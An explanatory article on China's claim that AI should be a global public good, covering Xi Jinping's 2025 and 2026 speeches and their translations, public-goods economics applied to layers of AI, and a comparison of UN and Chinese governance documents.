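# AI as a global public good: "safe, reliable and controllable" systems and the gap between nations

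## The claim and where it comes from

China's government is the most persistent advocate of the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) should be a global public good, which means, roughly, that all countries should share in its benefits. Chinese leaders usually add that AI systems should be "safe, reliable and controllable" and that the world should close the gap between countries that have AI and countries that lack it. To economists, a public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others and that is impractical to withhold from anyone. Diplomats use the term more loosely, for something a state says it supplies for the benefit of all.

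### The April 2025 remarks

On 25 April 2025 Xi Jinping, China's president and the head of its Communist Party, spoke about AI at a "collective study session" of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. These sessions take place roughly every six weeks, according to the translator's notes in the English version of *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated. An outside expert lectures on one policy issue, and then Xi gives a speech. The only earlier session on AI was in October 2018. DigiChina's *Forum* points out that Xinhua's report is the fullest public account of Xi's remarks, so the wording that everyone quotes is a paraphrase, not a transcript.

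The key passages are two neighbouring paragraphs near the end of Xinhua's own English version, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). In the first, Xi called for new laws, ethical guidelines, technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, "to ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable". In the second, he said AI "can serve as a global public good that benefits humanity" and urged wide international cooperation, help for the Global South (developing countries as a political group) and a contribution to "bridging the global AI divide".

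Most of the speech was about national strength, which a reader who saw only the public-good sentence would not guess. Xi wanted China to gain a first-mover advantage, master high-end chips and foundational software, and build an "independent, controllable" base of hardware and software. "Controllable" here seems to mean free of dependence on foreign suppliers, not kept under human direction. The speech's focus doesn't make the public-good sentence insincere, since a state can want both to lead and to share.

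The Chinese text matters here because the English versions differ. *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, prints the two languages side by side. Xinhua's English uses "global" public good where the Chinese has *guoji*, "international". The Chinese verb is *keyi shi*, "can be", which asserts a possibility. By September 2025 the verb was stronger. *Global cooperation in AI highlighted* (Cao, Tan and Deng, 2025) reported a message from Xi to an industry fair in Chongqing to the effect that AI "should be" an international public good.

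The gap between countries has several English names as well. The Chinese phrase in the April report is *zhineng honggou* (智能鸿沟). *Zhineng* means "intelligence" and is the second half of the Chinese term for artificial intelligence; *honggou* means a chasm or divide. Xinhua's translators wrote "AI divide", those at CSIS "intelligence divide" and those at CSET "intelligence rift". "Intelligence gaps" also appears, for example in the headline of Lin and Chen (2026), *From digital to embodied intelligence*, an interview in the state-run *Global Times*. An English reader could easily think "intelligence gap" refers to spying or to how clever people are. "AI divide" avoids that confusion and means the difference between countries in the ability to build, run, use and govern AI.

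### The Shanghai speech of July 2026

Xi returned to the subject on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, this time before a foreign audience. Vaid (2026) noted in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* that Xi was attending the conference in person for the first time. The other speakers included the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

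A full bilingual text exists. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, offered four observations:

1. Countries should be open with AI, encourage open source and share, so that every industry benefits.
2. They should keep AI "secure and controllable" through laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that it always stays under human control.
3. AI should not erode the diversity of civilizations, and humanity's common values should shape the values of AI.
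4. Countries should build a system of global governance in which the United Nations has an important role, help the Global South build capacity, bridge the divide and "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI".

Xi did not say what the injustice would be. Early in the speech he compares AI with steam power, electricity and the internet, so he presumably means that poorer countries came late to earlier technological revolutions and should not come late to this one. According to a photo caption in Vaid's report for Deutsche Welle, Xi wants to keep *China* from suffering new injustices. The sentence in the speech is about Global South countries, as is clear from the body of the report, though China counts itself among them (others dispute this).

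In the second observation, Xi asked for human control of AI and also objected to some of the restrictions that states place on each other. He asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He named nobody, but Vaid's report mentions American and European curbs on technology imports from China, which both governments justify on security grounds.

The wording had changed since April 2025. Xi called the gap *shuzhi honggou* (数智鸿沟), a term that combines "digital" and "intelligent", which the official English splits into "the AI and digital divides". The three-part formula is the same in Chinese as before, but the official English is now "safe, secure and controllable". The first Chinese word, *anquan*, covers both safety and security. The second, *kekao*, means "reliable", which the new English omits. The full formula also appears outside the four observations,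 where Xi describes China's own laws and rules.

A larger change is in what is called a public good. In April 2025, the claim was that AI itself could be one. Later, in Shanghai, Xi said that China is committed to providing "international public goods relating to AI", and listed resolutions, plans and a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in the city that week. *Riding the wave of innovation* (Xiong, 2026), a Xinhua article from November, also calls WAICO a public good. This later claim is about what a government does, so it could be true even if AI itself were nothing like a public good.

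### The argument, reconstructed

Xi mentioned safety and closing the divide alongside the goal of making AI a public good, but in neither speech did he say that AI can be a public good only if both are achieved. Listeners have to infer how the three are related. If they are separate aims, a world with unsafe AI or a lasting divide could still achieve the others. But if safety and a closed divide are conditions, AI cannot be a public good without both.

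Commentators come closer to an explicit argument. Xue and Chen (2026) give the fullest Chinese version in *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods*, which the party newspaper *People's Daily* ran on its theory page in August. Xue Lan is a dean at Tsinghua University, and Chen Ying is a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. They warn of severe consequences if a system's goals drift from what people intend and nobody intervenes in time. They add that when many applications use similar underlying models, one flaw can make them all fail at once in many countries, so no country can cope alone. They also argue that without trained people and infrastructure, AI may widen the gap between nations that it was supposed to narrow.

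Yet Xue and Chen also urge all nations to treat the security, reliability and control of AI as international public goods in themselves. On this third view, safety is part of what states should supply to each other, rather than a condition that AI must meet first.

The argument has supporters with no tie to Beijing. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal for international cooperation on advanced AI, argues that national policies and market forces cannot by themselves realize the benefits of AI and distribute them fairly. Countries will have to cooperate to meet both conditions and give people "widespread access to safe AI".

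Put in its strongest form, the argument runs like this:

1. All countries can share the benefits of AI.
2. Those benefits will reach everyone only if AI systems are safe, reliable and controllable.
3. They will reach everyone only if the AI divide closes.
4. So states should secure both conditions through international cooperation.

This argument is a reconstruction that no official has stated in this form, and someone who likes the slogan could reject one of the steps. The reconstruction is useful because each step can be tested and could turn out to be false.

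In the opening premise, "public good" means more than "shareable". Countries can share grain, but grain is not a public good, because two people cannot eat the same grain. Whether AI is different depends on which part of AI is meant, as discussed in *What a public good is, and which parts of AI are one*.

The safety premise is a strong claim. Cars brought large benefits for decades before seat belts became common, so an unsafe technology can do a lot of good. Defending the "only if" requires showing that AI's dangers are of a different order, or that the harms fall on people who get few of the benefits. The sections *What "safe and reliable" requires* and *What "controllable" means, and who does the controlling* cover the evidence.

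Whether the premise about the divide is true depends mostly on what "closes" means. If it means that people everywhere can use good AI, the premise is nearly true by definition, but if it means that every country can build its own, the premise is probably false, since many countries benefit from medicines they don't manufacture. *The gap between nations: what it is and how wide* covers the versions in between. The two conditions may also conflict, because the quickest way to spread AI is to give it away, and a developer cannot recall what it has given away. *Open-weight models: wide access against control* discusses that conflict.

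The conclusion also needs the premise that states acting separately won't meet the conditions. The *Framework Convention* supplies it, and Xue and Chen argue for it in the case of safety. The argument still doesn't settle who should organize the cooperation or on what terms. The sections *How governments use the phrase "international public good"*, *China's offer: the World AI Cooperation Organization and its programmes* and *The United Nations route and the American alternative* cover the rival answers. *What the public-good framing leaves out* considers whether meeting the two conditions would be enough.

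### Models, weights and who makes them

The AI *models* discussed here are programs whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called *weights* or parameters. A computer sets the weights during training by processing huge amounts of text, images or other data and gradually adjusting them to improve the model's outputs. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Xue and Chen.

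A trained model's weights are a file that is easy to copy. The developer can keep the file private and sell access to the model over the internet, as the makers of Claude and GPT do, or publish it. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes *open weights*, which anyone may download and run, from *open source*, where the developer also releases the training data and code. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, all publish weights. But running a downloaded model can take far more memory than a personal computer has. Kimi K3 would need 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per weight.

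The hardware side is called *compute*, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models. It is scarce and unevenly spread. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) and finds that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country.

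A *frontier model* is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. In late 2026 three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models open to the public, and Chinese developers follow some months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the distance on 3 December by taking the score of each leading open-weight model and looking back to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched it:

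| Model | Developer | Weights | Score | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | closed | 368 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | open | 337 | 93 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | open | 323 | 177 |

Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept to themselves, so the true lag could be longer.

Very few other countries are near the top. For 2025, Stanford HAI counted 50 "notable" models from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Notable models are a broader class than frontier models, and the count uses a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. The list is not exhaustive and may well miss models that got little attention abroad. But Xue and Chen, writing from one of the two leading countries, similarly say that the countries that truly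 master the core technology "can be counted on one hand".

Cost explains a good deal of this. Companies produced 87 of the notable models of 2025, while universities working alone produced one. American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion that year, which few governments could match. Public computing resources are also uneven. Stanford HAI counts 85 public or partly public AI supercomputers in China by 2025, 3 in the Middle East and North Africa, and 2 in South Asia. Skilled people are scarce too, and a country that has trained them still needs chips for them to use.

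Smaller countries do build models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. It also describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal. Both models serve their purpose without being frontier models. For the most capable systems, however, most governments can either pay a foreign company for access or download foreign weights and find the computers to run them.

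## What a public good is, and which parts of AI are one

A government can download a model's weights without leaving fewer for anyone else, but when it buys a chip to run the model on, nobody else can have that chip. Economists classify goods by differences of this kind. The first premise of the argument for AI as a global public good is that all countries can share its benefits, and the economists' classification helps to settle whether that is true.

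### Rivalry and exclusion

A good is *rival* if one party's use leaves less of it for others, and *non-rival* if it doesn't. Bread is rival. A radio broadcast is non-rival, since a new listener takes nothing from the old ones. A good is *excludable* if its supplier can practicably keep people from using it, and *non-excludable* otherwise. The word "practicably" matters: a city could fence off every lit street and charge admission, but the fences would cost more than the lamps. The two properties together give four kinds of good:

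| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: food, smartphones | Common-pool good: ocean fish, groundwater |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: streaming services, academic journals | Public good: street lighting, a stable climate |

A public good is *global* when its benefits cross all borders. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war as examples in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.

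Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, traces this scheme to two American economists, friends who disagreed for years about which property mattered more. Paul Samuelson's 1954 paper defined public goods by non-rivalry alone. Richard Musgrave thought exclusion mattered more, because a seller who cannot turn away people who don't pay will struggle to collect any money. He combined both properties in a paper published in 1969, and his 1973 textbook with his wife, Peggy, contained the first table of the four kinds.

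Samuelson's side of the dispute is useful for thinking about AI. He imagined a toll collector on an uncrowded road. The collector can charge drivers, but anyone who turns back at the booth loses a trip that would have left nobody worse off. Excluding people may therefore be wasteful even where it is possible, and Musgrave eventually accepted this. Many club goods are non-rival goods with restricted access.

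Few real goods fit into one category. According to Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician*, Stephen Enke objected in 1955 that highways, hospitals and libraries get crowded, so most of what governments supply falls outside Samuelson's definition. Samuelson conceded that the pure public good was an extreme case, but replied that a good that isn't at one extreme need not be at the other. *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a chapter by the economist James Buchanan, also calls the strict definition highly restrictive. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), follows the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom in treating rivalry and excludability as matters of degree. For example, a road that is non-rival at dawn can become rival as traffic builds up at rush hour.

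### How much to supply

The buyer of a private good can stop when one more unit is worth less than its price. With a public good, everybody uses the same unit, so the sensible comparison is between the unit's cost and its worth to all users together. *Samuelson's condition* expresses this. Supply is efficient at the quantity where

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB₁ is the marginal benefit to the first user, or what one more unit would be worth to that user, and so on for all *n* users. MC is the marginal cost, or what one more unit would cost to produce. An outcome is "efficient" if nobody could gain from a change without somebody else losing. An efficient outcome can still be unfair, and Samuelson left fairness to a separate ethical judgement.

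Suppose that a study of how AI systems fail would cost 10, and that it is worth 6 to country A, 5 to country B and 4 to country C. Together they would gain 15, so the study is worth doing, with 5 to spare. Yet no single country values it at 10, so none pays for it alone. Now suppose that a second study would also cost 10 but would be worth only 4, 3 and 2, because the first has already found the commonest failures. The total is 9, so the countries should stop at one study. (The condition holds as an exact equation only when the quantity can vary smoothly. With whole studies, the rule is to continue as long as the next one is worth more to everyone together than it costs.)

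The three countries could split the bill in proportion to what they gain. A would pay 4, B about 3.3 and C about 2.7, and each would gain more than it paid. But only C's government knows what the study is worth to C. If it pretends to have no interest, A and B still value the study at 11 between them, so they go ahead without C, which then gets a benefit of 4 without paying. If A's government tried the same thing, B and C would drop the study, because together they value it at only 9.

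Samuelson concluded from problems of this kind that no market or decentralised vote could determine the efficient amount of a public good. Hammond observes that Samuelson did not say what would work instead.

### Free riders and privileged groups

C's government in this example is *free-riding*, which means enjoying a good without helping to pay for it. The temptation grows with the number of beneficiaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, since each sees that the project will fail without him, but that a thousand people can hardly manage it. Musgrave explained the mechanism in a 1939 footnote. When many people pay, one of them can pay less without noticeably affecting the service or provoking reprisals, but if everyone does this, the service shrinks. A's absence is obvious among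 three countries, but most governments of the 193 United Nations members could reasonably think that theirs would hardly matter.

Some groups avoid the free-rider problem because one member values the good enough to pay for it alone. The economist Mancur Olson, who extended the free-rider argument to collective action in general in 1965, called such a group *privileged*. If the first study were worth 12 to A instead of 6, A would pay the whole 10 and still gain 2, and B and C would get their 9 without paying.

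Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers may sometimes act as A does in AI safety, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests but also help others. They add that powers acting separately may intensify a race between them, which would undo some of the benefit. Even without a race, a privileged group can end up with too little of a public good. Suppose a second study, again costing 10, is worth 8 to A and 5 to the other two together. Its total value of 13 makes it worth doing, but A won't do it alone.

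### How contributions add up

Money from one country isn't always as useful as money from another, though the discussion so far has assumed it is. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the amount of a public good a community gets may be the sum of its members' contributions, the smallest of them or the largest. In the table, X is the amount that everyone enjoys, and x₁, x₂ and so on are what each country contributes, in whatever unit of effort or quality suits the case. The AI examples follow Blomquist and colleagues.

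| Rule | Formula | Possible AI example | X if three countries contribute 5, 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Joint work on standards for assessing safety | 9 |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | Basic safety monitoring wherever anyone builds or runs AI | 1 |
| Single best effort | X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | A breakthrough in proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended | 5 |

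Under the sum rule, an extra unit from any country raises the total by one. Under the weakest-link rule, only an extra unit from the third country helps. Under the best-effort rule, the third country could quadruple its contribution from 1 to 4 without changing the result, because the largest contribution would still be 5.

Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* groups global public goods in much the same way. Aggregate efforts depend on all states together, weakest links depend on the states that contribute least, and single best efforts depend on one state or a few. A review of *Why Cooperate?* gives a missile system for deflecting asteroids as an example of a single best effort. A country that could build one would probably gain more than the full cost, so it has a reason to build it alone. But such goods tend to be undersupplied, because each capable government would rather another government paid.

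This fits Hirshleifer's finding that undersupply is milder than usual under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-effort rule. A country that cuts its contribution to a weakest-link good lowers the level for everyone, including itself, so it gains nothing by free-riding. With a best-effort good, a country can do nothing and hope that another succeeds. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules in experiments where players moved in sequence, and the results strongly supported the theory. These results may not carry over to governments, which have other reasons to cooperate or refuse.

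The weakest-link result is also less comforting when countries differ a lot. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to the earlier paper, considers two parties who each match the other's contribution up to the level they would choose for themselves. If A would like a level of 5 and B would like 3, both settle at 3, although the efficient level lies in between. A rich country in A's position might do better to pay for B's monitoring than to improve its own. So where AI risks follow the weakest-link rule, rich states have a selfish reason to help poorer ones build capacity.

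Between the sum and the weakest link are mixed cases. Hirshleifer ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

This is the ordinary sum if every weight is 1, and the weakest link if the first weight is 1 and the others are 0. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, contributions of 1, 3 and 5 give 1 + 1.5 + 1.25 = 3.75, so the smallest contribution has the most weight but the larger ones still help. Decreasing weights like these seem more realistic for efforts such as keeping criminals from misusing AI, where one careless country weakens everybody's protection but doesn't eliminate it.

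Economists including Todd Sandler have applied these ideas to relations between states. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that for these softened cases, known as "weaker-link" goods, countries can set up self-enforcing arrangements that leave them better off than if they acted separately. But the model starts with identical countries, and in AI two countries are far ahead of the rest.

### AI, layer by layer

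"AI" covers research papers, files, services, machines and people's work. These are different kinds of good:

| Part of AI | Rival? | Excludable? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scientific knowledge | No | No | Public |
| Published safety methods | No | No | Public |
| Model weights that a developer keeps private | No | Yes | Club |
| Model weights that a developer has published | No | No | Public |
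| Paid online access to a model | Partly | Yes | Club, close to private when demand is high |
| Chips and electricity | Yes | Yes | Private |
| Skilled people's working time | Yes | Yes | Private |
| A broadcast storm forecast | No | No | Public |

A storm forecast is the clearest example of a public good in AI. Google DeepMind has an AI model that forecasts hurricanes, and a weather service can use such a forecast to broadcast a warning to everyone in a storm's path.

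When one fishing crew hears such a forecast on the radio, other crews can still use it, and the broadcaster can't restrict it to boats whose owners have paid. The forecast is perhaps not fully global, since a landlocked country gains little from it directly. It also has to reach people who can act on it, which may depend on rival goods such as seats on an evacuation bus. But the warning itself is about as pure a public good as AI produces. By contrast, an AI system's advice on one company's contract mainly benefits that company, which can keep it secret.

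Published knowledge is nearly as clear a case. Any number of laboratories can use a published training technique if they employ someone who understands it. Before publication, a company can treat the technique as a trade secret, which makes it a club good with a single member. Such secrets don't always last, and Blomquist and colleagues expect that advances in making AI systems more robust or easier to interpret will eventually influence practice across the field, even if intellectual property law restricts them for a time.

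Published safety methods belong in the same cell, but some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, so a state may leave it unpublished to keep it from rivals. Work that makes a system's reasoning more reliable, for example, could help a rival build a stronger system, while a procedure for responding to incidents gives a rival little to exploit.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, they change from a club good to a public good. Copying the file never uses it up, but after publication the developer can no longer keep people from getting it. *Open-weight models: wide access against control* discusses the consequences. Running the model is a separate matter because it takes chips and electricity.

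Paid online access is close to a club good, because the company can turn away anyone without an account, but it is partly rival. Each answer takes chip time and electricity, and some users have to wait when demand exceeds capacity. Samuelson's objection to charging for an uncrowded road therefore applies only in part. If an answer costs the company 1 cent to produce and the price is 5 cents, a user who values the answer at 3 cents will go without, although serving that user would have created 2 cents of value. A price of zero would also cause losses, because people would ask for answers worth less than the cent they cost. At a price of 1 cent, the company would have nothing left to pay for training the model. Governments could cover training costs from taxes, but they would then face the free-rider problem among themselves.

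Chips and electricity are private goods. Blomquist and colleagues put computing infrastructure, research funding and specialised talent in the same category, even when people use them for safety work. Public ownership doesn't change this, because an hour that one team uses on a state-owned supercomputer is unavailable to other teams. If the state let everyone use the machine for free, it would become a common-pool good, like a fishery, and users would overcrowd it.

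Skilled people's working time is a rival good. An engineer who leaves Nairobi for a job in San Francisco cannot spend those working hours maintaining a Kenyan hospital's systems. The engineer's knowledge is non-rival and could spread through teaching, but teaching takes time away from other work.

Most of these goods are useful only in combination. A country's supply of AI often follows something like the weakest-link rule, except that the weakest link is an input rather than a country. Suppose a country can make unlimited copies of a model it has downloaded. Its chips could produce 10 million answers a day, but its technicians can keep only enough machines running for 3 million. Another free model would not raise that number. Stinckwich and colleagues similarly conclude that a system with an open licence can still be out of reach for most people, because the data, computers and expertise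 it requires are elsewhere.

AI therefore includes more than one kind of good. The premise that all countries can share its benefits is true of the public layers, but for benefits that also depend on chips and trained staff, it is true only if someone pays for these in each country.

### Is publicness a policy choice?

Inge Kaul and other economists who study global public goods would reply that this sorting treats a good's public status as fixed, when governments partly decide it. In their view, that status depends on both the nature of the good and what societies decide to do with it. Laws, prices and technical design can open a good to everyone or close it off.

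Satellite navigation can reasonably be classed as a public good or a club good, depending on whether its operator restricts the signal. The review of *Why Cooperate?* treats it as a public good "in the absence of exclusion mechanisms", while Blomquist and colleagues list satellite networks among club goods. Until 2000, the US government deliberately degraded the signal that civilians received from its Global Positioning System.

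Patents also support Kaul's view. An invention is non-rival by nature, but patent law lets the inventor keep others from using it for a limited period, usually twenty years. During that period the right to use the invention resembles a club good. Afterwards the invention becomes a public good, although the idea itself has not changed. Like the toll booth, a patent shuts out users who would have cost nobody anything, but it gives inventors a reason to invent and to publish a description that everyone may read immediately. A government that wanted more AI techniques in the public domain could shorten patents or fund the research, but changing patent law would not affect techniques that companies keep secret.

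Export controls have more mixed effects, which depend on the good. In early 2025, Blomquist and colleagues saw the Biden administration's moves to restrict transfers of AI technology as creating exclusion that could split the world into AI "haves" and "have-nots". The rules have since changed. When a government bars the export of unpublished weights or technical knowledge, it keeps from other countries something they could have used with almost no loss to anyone, so policy decides who can share these goods. Chips are rival with or without controls. A control determines which countries go without, and lifting it lets more buyers compete for the same supply.

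Kaul's reply is convincing about exclusion but much less so about rivalry. Governments can't remove rivalry by law, though they can ease it by paying for more capacity, as a wider road eases traffic.

Governments can, however, give private goods to everyone. Musgrave used the term *merit goods* for things a community considers too important to leave to the market, such as housing for the poor, school lunches and health care. Desmarais-Tremblay explains that these need not be non-rival or non-excludable. Someone who calls AI a public good while asking for data centres and training in poor countries may have something like a merit good in mind. That is a coherent aim, but it costs more than sharing safety methods. Another country can use a published method for almost nothing, whereas someone has to pay for each additional data centre.

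## How governments use the phrase "international public good"

Economists define a public good by its properties, regardless of who supplies it. A lighthouse, for example, is a public good whichever government built it. In diplomacy, the phrase "international public good" is mostly about the supplier. A government that uses it is claiming to provide something for the world, or asking others to, and this may be a port, a training course or a paid cloud service.

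This difference suggests we can test whether someone cares about the good itself or mainly wants to be its supplier by asking whether they would object to a rival supplying it.

### From Kindleberger to the Belt and Road

The idea of a country that provides for the world owes much to Charles Kindleberger, an American economic historian. Kindleberger blamed the depth of the 1930s Depression on the lack of a country able and willing to steady the world economy. In the nineteenth century Britain had kept its market open, lent abroad and supplied cash in financial panics. By 1929 it could no longer do so, and the United States was not yet willing to take over. This stability benefits every trading country, including those that do nothing to maintain it. A national government can tax people to pay for such things, but there is no world government to do the same, a problem reflected in the title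 of Kindleberger (1986), *International Public Good without International Government*. Kindleberger thought some country had to take charge and accept the responsibility.

Political scientists built a theory of "hegemonic stability" on this argument, generalising from two periods of unusually open trade, one under British dominance in the late 1800s and the other under American dominance around 1950. Two cases are too few to support a theory well, and critics replied that a small group of states could do the job together. But the argument is attractive to any leading power, which can use it to present its dominance as a service to everyone else. By Kindleberger's reasoning, any country that is able and willing could fill the role.

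China's government described the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad, as a public good before it used the term for AI. *A Global Community of Shared Future* (2023), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, presents the initiative as a public good that China provides to the world. Most of it does not meet the economists' definition, because two ships cannot use the same berth at once and a railway can turn away passengers without tickets. The host country also often has to repay the construction loan. Cheaper trade along a route may benefit countries that paid nothing, but the phrase describes China's role as a provider much better than it describes the ports.

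China's AI diplomacy is directly linked to this programme. Xi announced proposals on governing AI at a Belt and Road Forum in October 2023, according to the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (China's UN mission, 2023).

### Seven documents compared

China's government issued those proposals as the *Global AI Governance Initiative* in 2023, then published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* at the Shanghai conference in July 2025.

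The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on non-military AI in 2024, both by consensus. The United States introduced resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), in March. China led the work on resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which followed in July.

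In September 2024, UN member states agreed on the *Global Digital Compact*, a list of commitments on digital technology. The same month, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose members served in a personal capacity, published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The latest document is the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Its endorsers are 90 countries, including China and the United States, and two international organisations.

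| Document | What it treats as public or shared | Who is to supply it | What duty follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative (China, October 2023) | AI knowledge and open-source technology; no mention of a "public good" | All countries | Help developing countries; don't obstruct other countries' AI |
| Resolution 78/265 (US-led, March 2024) | "Digital public goods" | Member states, with companies and others invited to join | Assist developing countries; stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law |
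| Resolution 78/311 (China-led, July 2024) | "Digital public goods" | Developed countries, and developing countries "in a position to do so" | Expand capacity-building; provide a non-discriminatory business environment |
| Global Digital Compact (September 2024) | Open software, data, AI models, standards and content | Governments, companies, researchers and others together | Develop and maintain these by 2030; invest more |
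| Governing AI for Humanity (September 2024) | Access to what countries need to use AI | A global fund with public and private contributors | None; these are experts' recommendations |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan (China, July 2025) | AI itself | "Leading countries in AI" | Support developing countries; reduce technology barriers |
| New Delhi declaration (February 2026) | Voluntary "commons" of tools and examples; no mention of a "public good" | Nobody in particular | None; everything is voluntary |

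The Action Plan is the only place where a government calls the technology itself a public good, and its wording is firmer in English than in Chinese. The official English says AI *is* "an international public good that benefits humanity". The Chinese original, which China (2025) included in a submission to a UN commission, says *ye keyi shi*, "can also be", which the newsletter Sinocism translated as "can also serve as". Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun also said without qualification that "Artificial intelligence is a global public good", according to *Toward a Shared Future*, a report by the Kenyan broadcaster KBC. A year later, Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) described Xi's vision that AI "should be" a public good.

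"AI *is* a public good", "AI *can be* a public good" and "AI *should be* a public good" are three different claims. The first is false for chips and paid services. The second is true but modest, since parts of AI already are public goods. The third is a demand that somebody has to meet. The translator may have used "is" only to make the English read smoothly, but foreign readers got a stronger claim than Chinese readers did.

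The narrower UN term, "digital public goods", mostly means things that people can copy. In the Compact, governments defined it as open software, data, AI models, standards and content that comply with the law "and do no harm". An economist would leave out the no-harm condition, because a harmful file can be as easy to copy as a useful one. With that condition, the Compact comes closest of the seven documents to the premise that AI must be safe before it can be a public good. Taken literally, the condition would exclude every general-purpose model, since people can use any of them to write a fraudulent letter.

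Resolution 78/311, which China led, also omits China's favourite formula, "safety, reliability, controllability". It uses the American wording, "safe, secure and trustworthy", and refers to human rights and intellectual property. China presumably accepted the change in 2024 to reach consensus. Its own formula returned a year later in the Action Plan, which needed no other government's consent.

The clause about suppliers in resolution 78/311 suits China well because it addresses developed countries "and those developing countries in a position to do so". China can therefore act as a donor without giving up its claim to be a developing country. The Assembly only "encourages" these states to do more, and in both resolutions technology transfer is to take place "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner may charge for it or refuse. The Action Plan also uses the verb "encourage" when it addresses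 "leading countries in AI", a phrase that must include the United States as well as China.

No document that both Washington and Beijing accepted contains the phrase "international public good". Its absence from the 2024 texts means little, because China hadn't used the phrase in its own 2023 proposals either. Its absence from the New Delhi declaration, which came seven months after the Action Plan, is better evidence that the phrase is hard to agree on, though the Indian hosts may simply have preferred their own phrase, "democratizing AI resources".

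### What a speaker gains

A government that says it supplies public goods is claiming to be a leader, and the claim is easier to make if the term is broad. At the 2025 conference in Shanghai, the organisers launched a Center for Global AI Innovative Governance that aims to deliver "a broad range of international public goods", according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025). A year later the centre, which is at Fudan University, published *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a long account of what China supplies. A team under the centre's secretary general, Yao Xu, wrote it.

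Some of Yao's items are public goods by any definition. China's weather service runs an early-warning system called Mazu, which was providing data to 153 countries and regions by April 2026. But Yao also includes Tencent's plan to spend more than $150 million on a cloud business in Saudi Arabia, self-driving trucks at the English port of Felixstowe, and a system Malaysian palm growers use to tell when their fruit is ripe. Companies sell these things to customers, and counting them as Chinese public goods would mean counting an American company's data centre in Brazil as an American public good.

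The phrase also supports a moral case against export controls. If AI is a good for all humanity, a government that withholds it seems to be wronging everyone, not just protecting its own industry or security. China's diplomats made this case before they began using the phrase. In the 2023 proposals, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". In July 2024, Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, objected to attempts to monopolise AI resources, according to Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024). When the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311 that month, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its positive role and then attacked a proposed American rule to restrict investment in Chinese AI, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support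 on closing the gap*.

The case is stronger for knowledge than for chips, because chips are rival goods, but it doesn't refute the security argument. A state can believe that everyone should benefit from AI and still refuse to equip a possible enemy's army. China's government accepts that principle for its own technology. In the Action Plan, it calls for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources" without saying who decides what is sensitive, so the US government could agree to that wording and keep all its controls.

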